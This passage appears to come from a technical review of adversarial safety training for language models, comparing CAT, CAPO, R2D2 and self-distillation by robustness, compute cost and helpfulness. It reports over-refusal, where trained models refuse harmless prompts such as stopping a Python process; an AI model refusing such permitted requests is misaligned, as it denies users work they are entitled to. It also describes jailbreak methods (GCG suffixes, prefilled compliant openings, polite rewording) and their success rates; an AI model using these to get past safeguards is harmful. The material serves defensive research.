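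But the penalty acts directly only on the prompts in the retain set. If those prompts are all plainly harmless, it does not directly protect the model's answers to harmless questions that look dangerous.

### CAPO's preference loss

CAPO, the other method from Xhonneux and colleagues, has no retain set. Like the DPO loss in AdvGame, its loss depends on how far training has shifted the model's preference, here from the harmful reply to the refusal:

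$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

θ₀ stands for the original parameters. The original model sees the clean prompt, because attacking its prompt as well made training with DPO unstable. The loss is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of the refusal over the harmful reply under attack are e² ≈ 7.4 times what they were for the original model without an attack. The squared loss also penalises values of h above this, so CAPO needs no cut-offs. A smaller β moves the minimum to a larger h. Gemma models trained with a smaller β were more robust but scored lower on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their scores ranged from about 38% down to about 25%, the level expected from guessing.

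Xhonneux and colleagues say the loss implicitly limits the KL divergence from the original model, which prevents the trained model from refusing everything. But the loss compares the two models only on harmful requests, so any protection for ordinary prompts is indirect. That protection was incomplete on Mistral, where the CAPO model answered only 64% of harmless requests, even though its MMLU score of 54.1% was almost the same as the original's 54.3%.

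### Useful only without the chat template

Part of that discrepancy may come from how researchers run the tests. A chat model normally receives each message inside a *chat template*, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Researchers usually run MMLU without the template but run safety tests with it. A model can therefore refuse almost everything in chat and still get a good MMLU score.

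Xhonneux and colleagues found this problem in the Zephyr model that *HarmBench* had trained with R2D2. Without the template, it scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly more than the standard Zephyr. With the template, it refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", while the standard model answered all 40. The CAT version of Zephyr answered nearly all the harmless requests but refused 217 of the same MMLU questions, so one helpfulness test can miss a problem that another detects.

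The R2D2 model would tell a story when asked "Could you please tell me a story?", but it would also explain how to build a bomb when asked in the same polite form. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands beginning with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and the model had evidently learned to refuse requests based on their grammar. Polite rewording alone succeeded 12.5% of the time on this model, which GCG had failed to break.

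Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer a general explanation for *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Harmful training requests also contain harmless cues, and refusal training teaches the model to associate both kinds of cue with refusal. The model then refuses harmless requests that share the harmless cues. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which contains an alarming verb but asks only how to stop a computer program.

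### Learning from the model's own refusals

A fixed refusal target has another weakness. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so training on "Sorry, I can't do that" teaches the model what to write at the start of a reply, after "Sorry", after "Sorry, I", and so on. It doesn't directly teach the model what to write if the reply has already begun "Sure, here is". A prefilling attack can supply such an opening, and the model can also produce one by chance.

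Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore distinguish *safe entry*, beginning with a refusal, from *recovery*, switching to a refusal after a compliant opening. Their method, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), aims to teach both. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. In ASD, both start each round as the same model, but the student receives the attacked prompt x′, while the teacher receives the original request x, which it usually refuses.

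The student writes a reply y to x′. At every position t, ASD compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's, given the same partial reply:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x',y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

T is the reply's length, y_{<t} is the part already written, π_θ is the student and π_θ₀ is the frozen teacher. Suppose the reply so far is "To stage the attack,". The student continues with instructions 90% of the time and stops complying 10% of the time, while the teacher's figures are reversed. The divergence at that position is 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9, or about 1.76, and training lowers it by making the student more likely to stop complying. The student is therefore corrected where it actually goes wrong.

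The method applies this loss only to replies that the judge scores as harmful, and it drops requests that the teacher answers harmfully. To limit the damage to ordinary conversation, it also makes the same comparison on the student's replies to ordinary prompts, with student and teacher reading the same prompt. This term is called the *benign anchor*. After each round, the trained student becomes the next teacher. For Llama 3 8B, the teacher also received an instruction saying that the request was harmful and that it must refuse.

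### What the propositions prove

Akhondzadeh and colleagues support the method with three propositions about the *recovery probability* r(w), the chance that a reply beginning with the words w ends up explicitly refusing the request.

Proposition 1 concerns a compliant opening w where neither w nor any continuation of it appears in the training loss. Two models can then have the same training loss even though one always goes on to refuse after w and the other never does. Their overall refusal rates differ by at most the probability of producing w on their own. If the models begin one in 10,000 replies with "Sure, here is", an ordinary test would hardly distinguish them, but an attacker who supplies those words always gets a refusal from one and never from the other.

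DAT's away term does evaluate compliant openings, because it lowers the probability of each successive token of a harmful reply. Proposition 2 shows that this still does not determine whether the model recovers. Suppose the harmful reply continues "First," with "mix". The penalty is the same whether the model brings the probability of "mix" to zero by switching to "I can't help with this" or to "combine".

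Both propositions assume that a model's behaviour after one opening can vary independently of its behaviour after any other. Real networks use the same parameters for every opening, so training on one also changes behaviour after the others, and fine-tuning depends on this. The propositions therefore show which behaviour the loss doesn't constrain, but they don't predict what a trained network will do in those cases.

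Proposition 3 covers ASD itself, in an idealised form:

$$\big|\,r_\theta(x',w)-r_{\theta_0}(x,w)\,\big|\le\sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

K(w) is the total KL divergence between student and teacher over the rest of the reply after w, averaged over the student's possible continuations. If K(w) is small, the two must refuse with similar probability. For example, if the teacher recovers 95% of the time and K(w) is 0.02, the student recovers at least 85% of the time.

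The divergences add up over the reply, so even a small average can make the bound uninformative. An average of 0.01 per token gives K(w) = 2 over 200 tokens, and the bound then permits any recovery probability from 0 to 1. The bound also doesn't help if the teacher doesn't recover. A low training loss doesn't guarantee a small K(w), as Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. The loss averages over positions instead of adding them up, omits replies judged harmless, and merges all but the teacher's 100 most likely tokens into one category, which can hide differences. The loss also provides little training signal once attacks rarely succeed. In Qwen's fifth round, only one of 180 sampled replies qualified for the adversarial loss.

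### One refusal or many

Akhondzadeh and colleagues sent each of 100 harmful requests to each model 1,000 times without any attack. Qwen trained with DAT gave the same reply 99.66% of the time, and its 100,000 replies included only 268 different ones. The original Qwen gave 99,699 different replies and the ASD version 99,981. When the DAT model flatly refused a safe test prompt, it always replied, "Sorry, I can't do that."

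Repeating one sentence isn't unsafe in itself, since the sentence is a refusal. The model could have learned to refuse in general and simply use one wording most often. To check this, Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to a fixed set of texts as replies to 26 harmful requests. The table shows how the average log-probability per token changed from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains directly on one refusal for each request, with a benign anchor but no away term.

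| Model | Its own usual refusals | Other models' refusals | Generic refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DAT | +4.03 | −32.8 | −45.5 | −105.8 |
| Qwen, ASD | +1.04 | +1.59 | +0.75 | −0.83 |
| Llama, DAT | +2.78 | −6.18 | −9.60 | −23.3 |
| Llama, ASD | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.26 |
| Llama, SFT (one round) | +0.63 | −0.35 | −0.48 | −0.60 |

DAT made the refusal it trained on more likely and every other refusal far less likely, so it taught the model a specific string more than a general tendency to refuse. ASD made all three groups of refusals more likely. The SFT model shows DAT's pattern on a much smaller scale, which suggests that training on a single refusal causes the pattern and that an away term without cut-offs makes it much stronger. This evidence is limited because each model comes from a single training run and the column for its own refusals is based on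 one or two sentences.

ASD can also pass a template from teacher to student. After Akhondzadeh and colleagues applied two rounds of ASD to the DAT version of Qwen, one completion made up 99.89% of the replies. The teacher was the DAT model, so the student learned to match that model's one sentence.

### After a compliant opening

To test recovery, Akhondzadeh and colleagues used harmful answers that the original models had written to 30 requests. They gave each trained model the first few tokens of an answer and had it continue each opening eight times.

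Both versions of Qwen almost always refused when no opening was supplied. With an eight-token opening, the DAT version no longer refused directly, but it usually broke down instead of complying. Given the start of a program to record keystrokes, for instance, it wrote two lines of code and then repeated the Chinese word for "why". The ASD version still refused in a substantial share of cases. It refused more often than DAT at every opening length, though the gap narrowed as openings grew longer. In one case, it finished a sentence offering a script to track people without their consent, then wrote that it was just kidding and that this would be illegal.

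On Llama, ASD had no such advantage. After eight tokens, both versions complied 9% of the time, but DAT explicitly refused more often (16% compared with 6%). After 16 tokens, the ASD version complied slightly more often (13% compared with 11%). The results therefore support the claim that ASD teaches recovery on only one of the two models. An attacker also gains nothing from broken output, so DAT's failures here mainly show that its training left these replies unconstrained, as the propositions allow.

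### The cost in helpfulness

XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, measures over-refusal. The table gives percentages from Akhondzadeh and colleagues' tests.

| Model | Best-of-All ASR | MMLU | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100 | 78.9 | 84.0 |
| DAT | 44 | 77.3 | 50.0 |
| ASD, 5 rounds | 14 | 78.2 | 31.2 |
| DAT, then 2 rounds of ASD | 1 | 75.5 | 35.2 |
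| Llama 3 8B, original | 100 | 63.8 | 80.0 |
| DAT | 47 | 63.1 | 42.4 |
| ASD, 5 rounds | 23 | 63.3 | 56.8 |
| ASD, 7 rounds | 8 | 63.3 | 44.0 |

ASD lowered Qwen's MMLU score by less than one point but its XSTest score by more than 50 points. The trained model still answers exam questions about as well as before, but it refuses most safe prompts that sound dangerous. Hu and colleagues measured a somewhat smaller drop for DAT on Qwen, from 74.8% to 46.4%.

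The refusals track the words in the prompts. Of the prompts that use a word like "kill" in a harmless sense, the original Qwen refused 8%, the DAT version 20% and the ASD version 68%. For figurative language, the rates were 4%, 28% and 64%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues caution that such errors suggest sensitivity to surface cues but don't identify what the model learned. Some refusals are partial. When asked how to stop a Python process, the ASD model answered that this was inappropriate and then gave the commands.

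A good XSTest score can also be misleading if the model was trained on XSTest. Llama answered 79.2% of the safe prompts with Circuit Breakers, a defence that redirects the activations behind harmful replies, but Hu and colleagues point out that the defence's developers had used XSTest in training.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the benign anchor by removing it from Llama's training. All of these models used the same settings and the same initial attacks:

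| Llama 3 8B | Best-of-All ASR | MMLU | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD with anchor, 1 round | 98 | 63.9 | 75.6 |
| ASD without anchor, 1 round | 1 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT with anchor, 1 round | 51 | 63.9 | 40.4 |
| SFT with anchor, 3 rounds | 2 | 63.5 | 3.6 |
| SFT without anchor, 1 round | 4 | 63.5 | 1.2 |

Without the anchor, a single round of ASD produced a model that answered none of the safe prompts, even though its MMLU score fell by less than a point. The anchor prevented this collapse, but the anchored model could still be broken on 98 of the 100 requests. After one round, the anchor had therefore preserved helpfulness largely by limiting the effect of the safety training.

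The differences between the methods become clear after further rounds. After three rounds, SFT with an anchor had an attack success rate of 2% but answered only 3.6% of the safe prompts. The main Llama run of ASD reduced the attack success rate to 8% and still answered 44.0% of the safe prompts. After five rounds, it was both more robust and more helpful than DAT. This is a better trade-off, but the comparison with SFT isn't clean because the main ASD run used a lower learning rate and an extra instruction for the teacher, and half of its anchor prompts were safe requests that resemble harmful ones. The Qwen anchor had no such prompts, which may be why Qwen lost more helpfulness, but nobody has tested this.

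### Is the trade-off inherent?

A long-running debate about image classifiers bears on whether better training could avoid this cost. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a problem in which robustness and accuracy conflict however much data there is. The label y is +1 or −1. One reliable feature equals y 95% of the time, and an adversary making small changes can't reverse it. There are also many weak features, each with mean ηy. Each is so noisy that it is nearly useless alone, but averaging them gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

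An adversary who can shift every feature by 2η makes the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a −1 example. The attacked example then looks the same as an unaltered −1 example whose reliable feature happens to be wrong. A classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong. Such unaltered examples make up 5% of their class, while 95% of attacked examples look like this, so each percentage point of ordinary error can buy at most 19 points of accuracy under attack:

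$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\times\,\text{ordinary error}$$

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore gets at most 19% under attack. One that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% with or without an attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes don't overlap like this. In CIFAR-10, every test image differs from every training image of another class by at least 0.220 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack may change each value by at most 0.031. If classes are that far apart, assigning each image to the nearest class is both accurate and robust. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which generalise poorly. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap between training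 and test results for two robust methods.

Their proof assumes that the classifier knows the distance to every possible image of each class, so it shows that a good classifier exists but not that anyone can train one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and perfect ordinary accuracy is easy to learn, and argues that learning robustness still takes more data.

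In the meantime, developers have to choose a balance between robustness and helpfulness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into the share of examples it already gets wrong and the share it gets right but an attack can flip. Their training method, TRADES, balances the two with an explicit weight, much like the weight on a KL penalty or a benign anchor in training a chat model.

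For chat models, some of the conflict between safety and helpfulness is inherent. A nurse and a poisoner can send the same question about a lethal dose, and a model that sees only the question must treat them alike. But this doesn't explain the XSTest results, because those prompts, such as one asking how to kill a Python process, are safe as written. Refusing them is a mistake that better training could in principle correct, as Yang and colleagues argue for images.

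Experiments partly support this view. When Hu and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and of the attack on Llama, they could trade robustness for helpfulness within each method, but DAT gave better combinations of the two than CAT or MixAT. Better training data can improve the trade-off. Increasing the number of different attack prompts per request from 1 to 16 cut Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%, while the share of safe prompts answered stayed at around 40%. Xue and colleagues also report a better trade-off when training takes the harmless cues into account.

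*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Frequent refusal therefore doesn't guarantee safety. But the result doesn't show that a developer can make a given model safer without making it refuse more harmless prompts, because differences in training quality between models can hide a trade-off that each developer faces.

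Reasoning before answering may help when a prompt's meaning is unclear. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to examine unsafe interpretations of a request without letting them determine the final reply. The paper reports that this model refuses fewer harmless requests than an earlier model trained to reason about safety, and that it better resists attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reasoning.

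## How much computation does it take, and who gains when both sides spend more?

Besides making the model less helpful, adversarial training requires more computation, because the inner adversary runs the model many times before each update. Attackers also need computation for their searches, so the outcome depends partly on how much each side is willing to use.

### The cost of one update

A *forward pass* runs the model on a text to get its output, and a *backward pass* works back through the layers to get the gradient. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses the common estimate that, for a model with N parameters and a text of D tokens, a forward pass takes about 2ND operations and a backward pass about 4ND. Ordinary training needs one of each per example, or about 6ND operations in total.

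A continuous attack with K gradient steps needs K more of each:

$$6K\,ND+6\,ND=6(K+1)\,ND$$

An update with a ten-step attack therefore takes about 11 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The true figure is somewhat lower because the attack doesn't require parameter gradients, which account for about half the computation in a backward pass.

GCG takes far more computation because each step tests B candidate replacements with a forward pass each. One step takes B + 1 forward passes and one backward pass, or (2B + 6)ND operations. With B = 512, five steps take 5,150ND operations, 858 times as many as an ordinary update on the same example.

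Developers attack only part of each batch, which reduces the added computation. CAT, the embedding-attack method, attacks one example in eight and trains on ordinary prompts for the rest. Based on Xhonneux and colleagues' pass counts, a CAT update takes about 2.1 times as much computation as the same update without attacks. If R2D2, which trains against GCG, attacks the same share of its batch, its updates take about 96 times as much computation as they would without attacks.

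### Rechecking a published comparison

Xhonneux and colleagues compared the computation time of R2D2 with that of their own methods, CAT and CAPO, using Mistral 7B on one A100 processor.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per adversarial example | 2,565 | 10 | 10 |
| Backward passes per adversarial example | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Batch size | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Attacked examples per batch | 32 | 8 | 64 |
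| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Total passes listed | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

R2D2 uses five GCG steps. Each step runs the model forward on 512 candidates and once more to compute the gradient, for a total of 5 × 513 = 2,565 forward passes. Adding the five backward passes gives 2,570 passes, compared with CAT's 20, a ratio of 128.5. This ratio counts all passes equally, but if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the ratio of operations is 5,150 to 60, or about 86.

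The timings give a ratio in the same range. R2D2 takes 6.1 seconds per example in the batch and CAT takes 0.05, so R2D2 takes about 122 times as long. CAPO attacks all 64 examples, so by the paper's formulas its updates need about five times as many passes as CAT's, yet the table lists 3.2 seconds for both methods. CAPO trained on shorter texts, of at most 128 tokens compared with 256 for CAT, but that could explain only part of the gap between the expected and reported times.

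The paper claims that continuous training takes at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. That number is R2D2's total divided by CAPO's. The same ratio for CAT is 708, so 299 is correct as a minimum for the two methods.

The totals also don't follow from the first rows of the table. Multiplying passes per example by batch size and number of updates gives 1.3 billion for R2D2, which is too high because not every example in the batch is attacked. For CAPO it gives 460,800, which leaves out the passes for training itself. The formula for CAT's total uses 54 ordinary examples per batch instead of 56 (seven eighths of 64), but correcting this changes the total by only about 1%.

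A disagreement about R2D2's settings matters much more. *HarmBench* describes a run of 500 updates with eight attacked prompts each, while Xhonneux and colleagues assumed 2,000 updates with 32 each, a batch size they took from the released code. The attacks in the smaller run would need about 10.3 million passes, roughly 44 times CAT's total and 19 times CAPO's.

The reported running time is more consistent with the smaller run. *HarmBench* reports 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours, whereas 2,000 updates at 1,567.8 seconds each would take 871 processor-hours. CAT's 780 updates take about 42 minutes at the measured speed, so R2D2 used about 185 times as much processor time as CAT. The two runs still aren't directly comparable, because R2D2 also taught a base model to chat during the same run. Continuous attacks clearly reduce the computation needed for a whole training run, by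 a factor of about twenty to several hundred depending on the settings and the unit of measurement.

### Ways to save computation

R2D2 reduces the computation needed for GCG training by reusing a pool of prompts, but the resulting attacks are weaker and partly outdated. Its 500 updates used 4,000 attacked prompts. Building these from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours, ten times as long as the entire run.

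*HarmBench* credits the idea to work on fast adversarial training for images by Shafahi and colleagues in 2019. Their "free" adversarial training uses each backward pass to compute gradients for both the input and the parameters. The developer repeats each batch several times, and every repetition improves the attack and updates the model. To compensate, the developer makes fewer passes through the dataset, so training takes about as much computation as it would without attacks. But the model trains on unfinished attacks, and on the same examples several times in a row.

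Sharing gradients helps less with language models. In GCG it would save at most one of the 513 forward passes per step, because the rest are used to test candidates. It suits embedding attacks such as CAT's better. CAT's adversary raises the probability of a harmful reply and the away term lowers it, so one backward pass could provide the gradients for both. The toward term uses a different reply and would still need its own pass.

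Developers can also cut the attack to a single step, which reduces the computation for training on an attacked example from 11 times the ordinary amount to twice. In Xhonneux and colleagues' small test, one large step protected Gemma against GCG about as well as ten steps. They didn't try other attacks because of the computation required. Image models trained on single-step attacks have sometimes learned to defeat only those attacks, a failure the next section covers.

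*Low-rank adapters* (LoRA) mainly save memory. They leave the model's original weights unchanged and train a small correction to each weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The optimiser has far less to store, and the backward pass takes somewhat less computation. Forward passes take about as much as before, so adapters do little to speed up GCG.

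An adapter also restricts the outer minimum. If S is the set of models that the adapter can reach and φ is the robust loss, then

$$\min_{\theta\in S}\phi(\theta)\;\ge\;\min_{\theta}\phi(\theta)$$

The best model that training can reach may therefore be less robust than the best model overall. Xhonneux and colleagues also stored each weight in four bits during training. This saves more memory, but the adversary then attacks a rounded copy of the model, whose weaknesses may differ slightly from those of the full-precision version.

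### Training on shorter attacks

Longer adversarial suffixes are more effective but take longer to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked whether a model must train on long suffixes to resist them. They studied a simplified transformer that has one attention layer and predicts a number from examples in its prompt. The adversary appends M extra examples and perturbs them. For a prompt of fixed length, the part of their bound on the model's error that depends on the attack grows as

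$$\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}=\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4$$

If an attacker makes the suffix four times as long, doubling the length used in training keeps this term the same. This rule describes growth without specifying the constants, so it doesn't imply that training on 11-token suffixes is enough to stop a 120-token suffix, even though √120 is about 11.

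Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models against GCG, with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120. GCG's success rate had a correlation above 0.7 with √M_test/M_train on every model. This supports the general idea but not the square root specifically, because any formula that rises with the attack's length and falls with the training length would probably fit to some extent. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffix attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every setting they tried.

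For Vicuna, training time rose almost linearly with suffix length, by about 14 minutes per token. At that rate, training directly on 120-token suffixes would take about 36 hours, compared with 13.8 hours for 20 tokens. Very short suffixes save little more, because the model must still process the request and the target reply on every pass.

| Suffix tokens in training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
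|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B: hours | 10.2 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| Vicuna 7B: PAIR success (%) | 53 | 48 | 42 | 50 | 44 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: hours | 9.1 | 9.9 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: PAIR success (%) | 20 | 17 | 25 | 19 | 24 | 26 |

Without adversarial training, PAIR succeeded 84% of the time on Vicuna and 71% on Qwen. Training on even 5-token suffixes therefore gave considerable protection against rewritten prompts, but longer suffixes didn't consistently add to it. Longer suffixes did help against DeepInception, another attack that doesn't rely on a suffix. Its success rate on Vicuna was 76% without adversarial training, 39% after training on 5-token suffixes, 15% with 10 tokens and zero with 20 or more. On Qwen, 5 tokens were enough to bring it from 89% to zero. The correlation with √M_test/M_train was weak or absent for some suffix attacks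 that the models hadn't trained on. For two of those attacks, this was because training had already brought their success rates close to zero.

### The cost of judging and testing

Counts of training passes leave out the judge's computation. GCG needs no judge while it searches, because it only tracks the probability of a target opening. PAIR and Best-of-N need a full reply and a verdict for each attempt, so a test with 100 requests and 1,000 variations of each can require up to 100,000 replies and as many verdicts. *HarmBench* uses a judge with 13 billion parameters, so checking a reply from a 7-billion-parameter model takes almost twice as much arithmetic as generating it. However, the judge can process all the tokens in parallel, while the model must generate them one at a time.

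Shortening the replies would save computation but could distort the measured success rate. *HarmBench* found that the number of tokens generated could change this rate by up to 30% when the judge only looked for set phrases, so it fixed the length at 512 tokens for all its tests.

With continuous training, testing a model can take more computation than training it. Running GCG on 40 requests at 20 minutes each takes over 13 hours, about 19 times as long as a CAT training run. Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 requests for this reason, and their experiments still took at least 1,904 processor-hours. Developers who reduce the computation for training but not for testing may therefore have weaker evidence of robustness for each model.

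### How model size changes the cost

Howe and colleagues measured how robustness changes with model size and with spending on each side. They used ten Pythia models, which range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the versions tested, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models suit this purpose because they all had the same *pretraining*, the initial training on a large collection of text. The models had seven tasks:

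| Task | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Spam | Decides whether an email is spam |
| IMDB | Decides whether a film review is positive |
| Helpful | Picks the more helpful of two conversations |
| Harmless | Picks the more harmless of two conversations |
| PasswordMatch | Decides whether two strings are identical |
| WordLength | Decides which of two words is longer |
| StrongREJECT | Writes a reply to a harmful request |

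The first six are binary classification tasks. Only Qwen was tested on StrongREJECT, with GPT-4o judging the replies. The attacks were GCG, random tokens, and BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token while keeping several promising versions. An attack counted as a success only if the model had handled the example correctly before the attack.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On IMDB, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and on WordLength size made no apparent difference. *HarmBench* found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger Qwen models resisted attacks better on StrongREJECT, but Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training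 these models had received.

They then trained the classifiers adversarially, up to 11.6 billion parameters for Pythia and 7 billion for Qwen. Each round went as follows:

1. Attack 200 training examples using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the ordinary data. At most 800 come from the pool, with preference for recent attacks and those with a high loss.
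3. Train the model on these examples and save a copy for testing.

The number of GCG steps per attack rose from 8 at the start of training to 64 at the end, because a weak attack rarely succeeds against a model that has already trained for several rounds. The largest Pythia models trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, so that all sizes used similar amounts of computation.

Within five rounds of training, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. With longer training, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, whereas chat models became less helpful.

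Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. For example, if a model is ten times as large and needs half as many rounds, each round takes ten times as much computation, so the total is five times as high.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated the actual rate from the same group's public data on Pythia classifiers. He models the computation needed to reach a fixed safety target as

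$$B(N)=a\,N^{\alpha}$$

and finds α = 0.60 for bringing attack success below 10%, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A tenfold larger model would then need about four times as much adversarial training. Pretraining costs ten times as much for the larger model, because all Pythia sizes read the same 300 billion tokens. Adversarial training therefore takes up a smaller share of the total as models grow.

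Canale does not claim that this holds for the largest commercial models. The training recipe varied with model size, and his estimate covers one kind of robustness in one model family. He also proves that if the total burden comes from several kinds of failure that grow at different rates, a fit on small models underestimates the growth for large ones. This is because the fastest-growing kind eventually dominates the total.

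### When both sides double their spending

Canale's estimate holds the attack fixed, but a real attacker can respond by searching for longer. Howe and colleagues therefore calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. If A is the attacker's computation and T the defender's, a straight line on logarithmic axes corresponds to

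$$A=c\,T^{s}$$

where s is the slope. When the defender doubles T, the attacker must multiply A by 2^s to keep the same success rate. With a slope of 1, the attacker would have to double as well. Every slope Howe and colleagues report in their main comparison, Pythia on Spam, is below 1. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only 41% more computation each time the defender doubles, and an attacker who also doubles will succeed more often than before. Against attacks that differ from those used in training, the slopes are even worse for the defender.

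A single attack can take a lot of computation even when the slope is below 1. Before adversarial training, GCG succeeded on half of the Spam examples when it used a millionth of the model's pretraining computation on each email. Adversarial training that took 0.001% as much computation as pretraining reduced the success rate of the same attack to under 10%. Attacking one email at that strength therefore took about a tenth as much computation as the whole defence. The same training protects every email, but the attacker has to repeat the computation for each one unless they find a suffix that works on many inputs, as Zou and colleagues did for chat models.

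For larger models, the lines move upwards and to the left, so the attacker needs more computation for a given amount of training. If this continues, Howe and colleagues say, sufficiently large models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. This can happen even if every line has a slope below 1, because the defender can move from one model's line to another's. Suppose a small model takes 1 unit of computation to attack after 1 unit of training. With a slope of 0.5, training it for 100 units raises the attacker's computation to only 10. If a larger model takes 200 units to attack after 100 units of training, then moving to it from the small model with 1 unit of training multiplies the attacker's computation by 200 and the defender's by 100.

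Part of the shift follows from size alone. If a model were ten times as large but just as easy to fool, each attack and each training round would take ten times as much computation. The larger model's line would still lie above the smaller model's, because on the smaller model's line, ten times as much training computation raises the attacker's computation by less than ten times. To give the defender a lasting advantage, larger models must also need fewer rounds of training or make the attacker take more steps. Howe and colleagues found that they do need fewer rounds. The evidence on attack steps is mixed, since undefended Pythia models took more steps to break as they grew, while Qwen models of different sizes took similar numbers.

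Training methods that use less compute would help the defender, but they might not change the slope of the line, which matters most here. If an embedding attack gave the same robustness as GCG for a hundredth of the compute, the whole line would move left by a factor of 100 but keep its slope. An attacker could still catch up while increasing compute more slowly than the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that such methods might also improve the slope, but they haven't tested this.

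The adversarial training results come only from classifiers. Each task has one known correct answer and one wrong answer, so measuring success requires no judge. A chat model can word a bad response in countless ways, and its developer must also keep it from refusing harmless requests. The results apply most directly to filters that classify messages, which developers often use alongside chat models.

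In more recent work on chat models, the effect of size depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the computation needed to break Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and reports that the benefit of size differs between GCG and another jailbreak method. Size is a disadvantage in many-shot jailbreaking, according to Canale's review of earlier work, because larger models need fewer examples in the prompt before they comply.

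## Why do models overfit to the attacker they were trained against?

A model can resist the attack it was trained against and still fail badly under another. On Llama 3 8B, training against CAT's embedding attacks cut GCG's success rate to 4%, but Inpainting still succeeded on 88% of requests. Researchers call this overfitting, but they also use the word for other failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

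| Failure | How to recognise it | Seen in language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic overfitting | Multi-step attacks suddenly succeed almost every time, even on training examples, while single-step attacks fail | No clear case, only in image models |
| Robust overfitting | As training continues, the attack fails more often on training examples but succeeds more often on new ones | No clear case, only in image models |
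| Gradient masking | Attacks that follow the gradient fail, while other searches over the same changes succeed | In text classifiers |
| Attack-family overfitting | Attacks like the one in training fail, while a different kind succeeds | Yes, including chat models |

### Catastrophic overfitting

Goodfellow and colleagues' original attack moved every pixel by ε in a single step. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that training on such attacks can work but sometimes collapses. In this collapse, which they named catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under a multi-step attack quickly drops to 0%, even on the training images. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ε equal to 8 colour levels and a 50-step test attack restarted ten times.

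| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under multi-step attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One step of ε from the original image | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1 | 38.9 |
| One step of ε from a random start | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| One step of 2ε from a random start | 86.1 | 0.0 |
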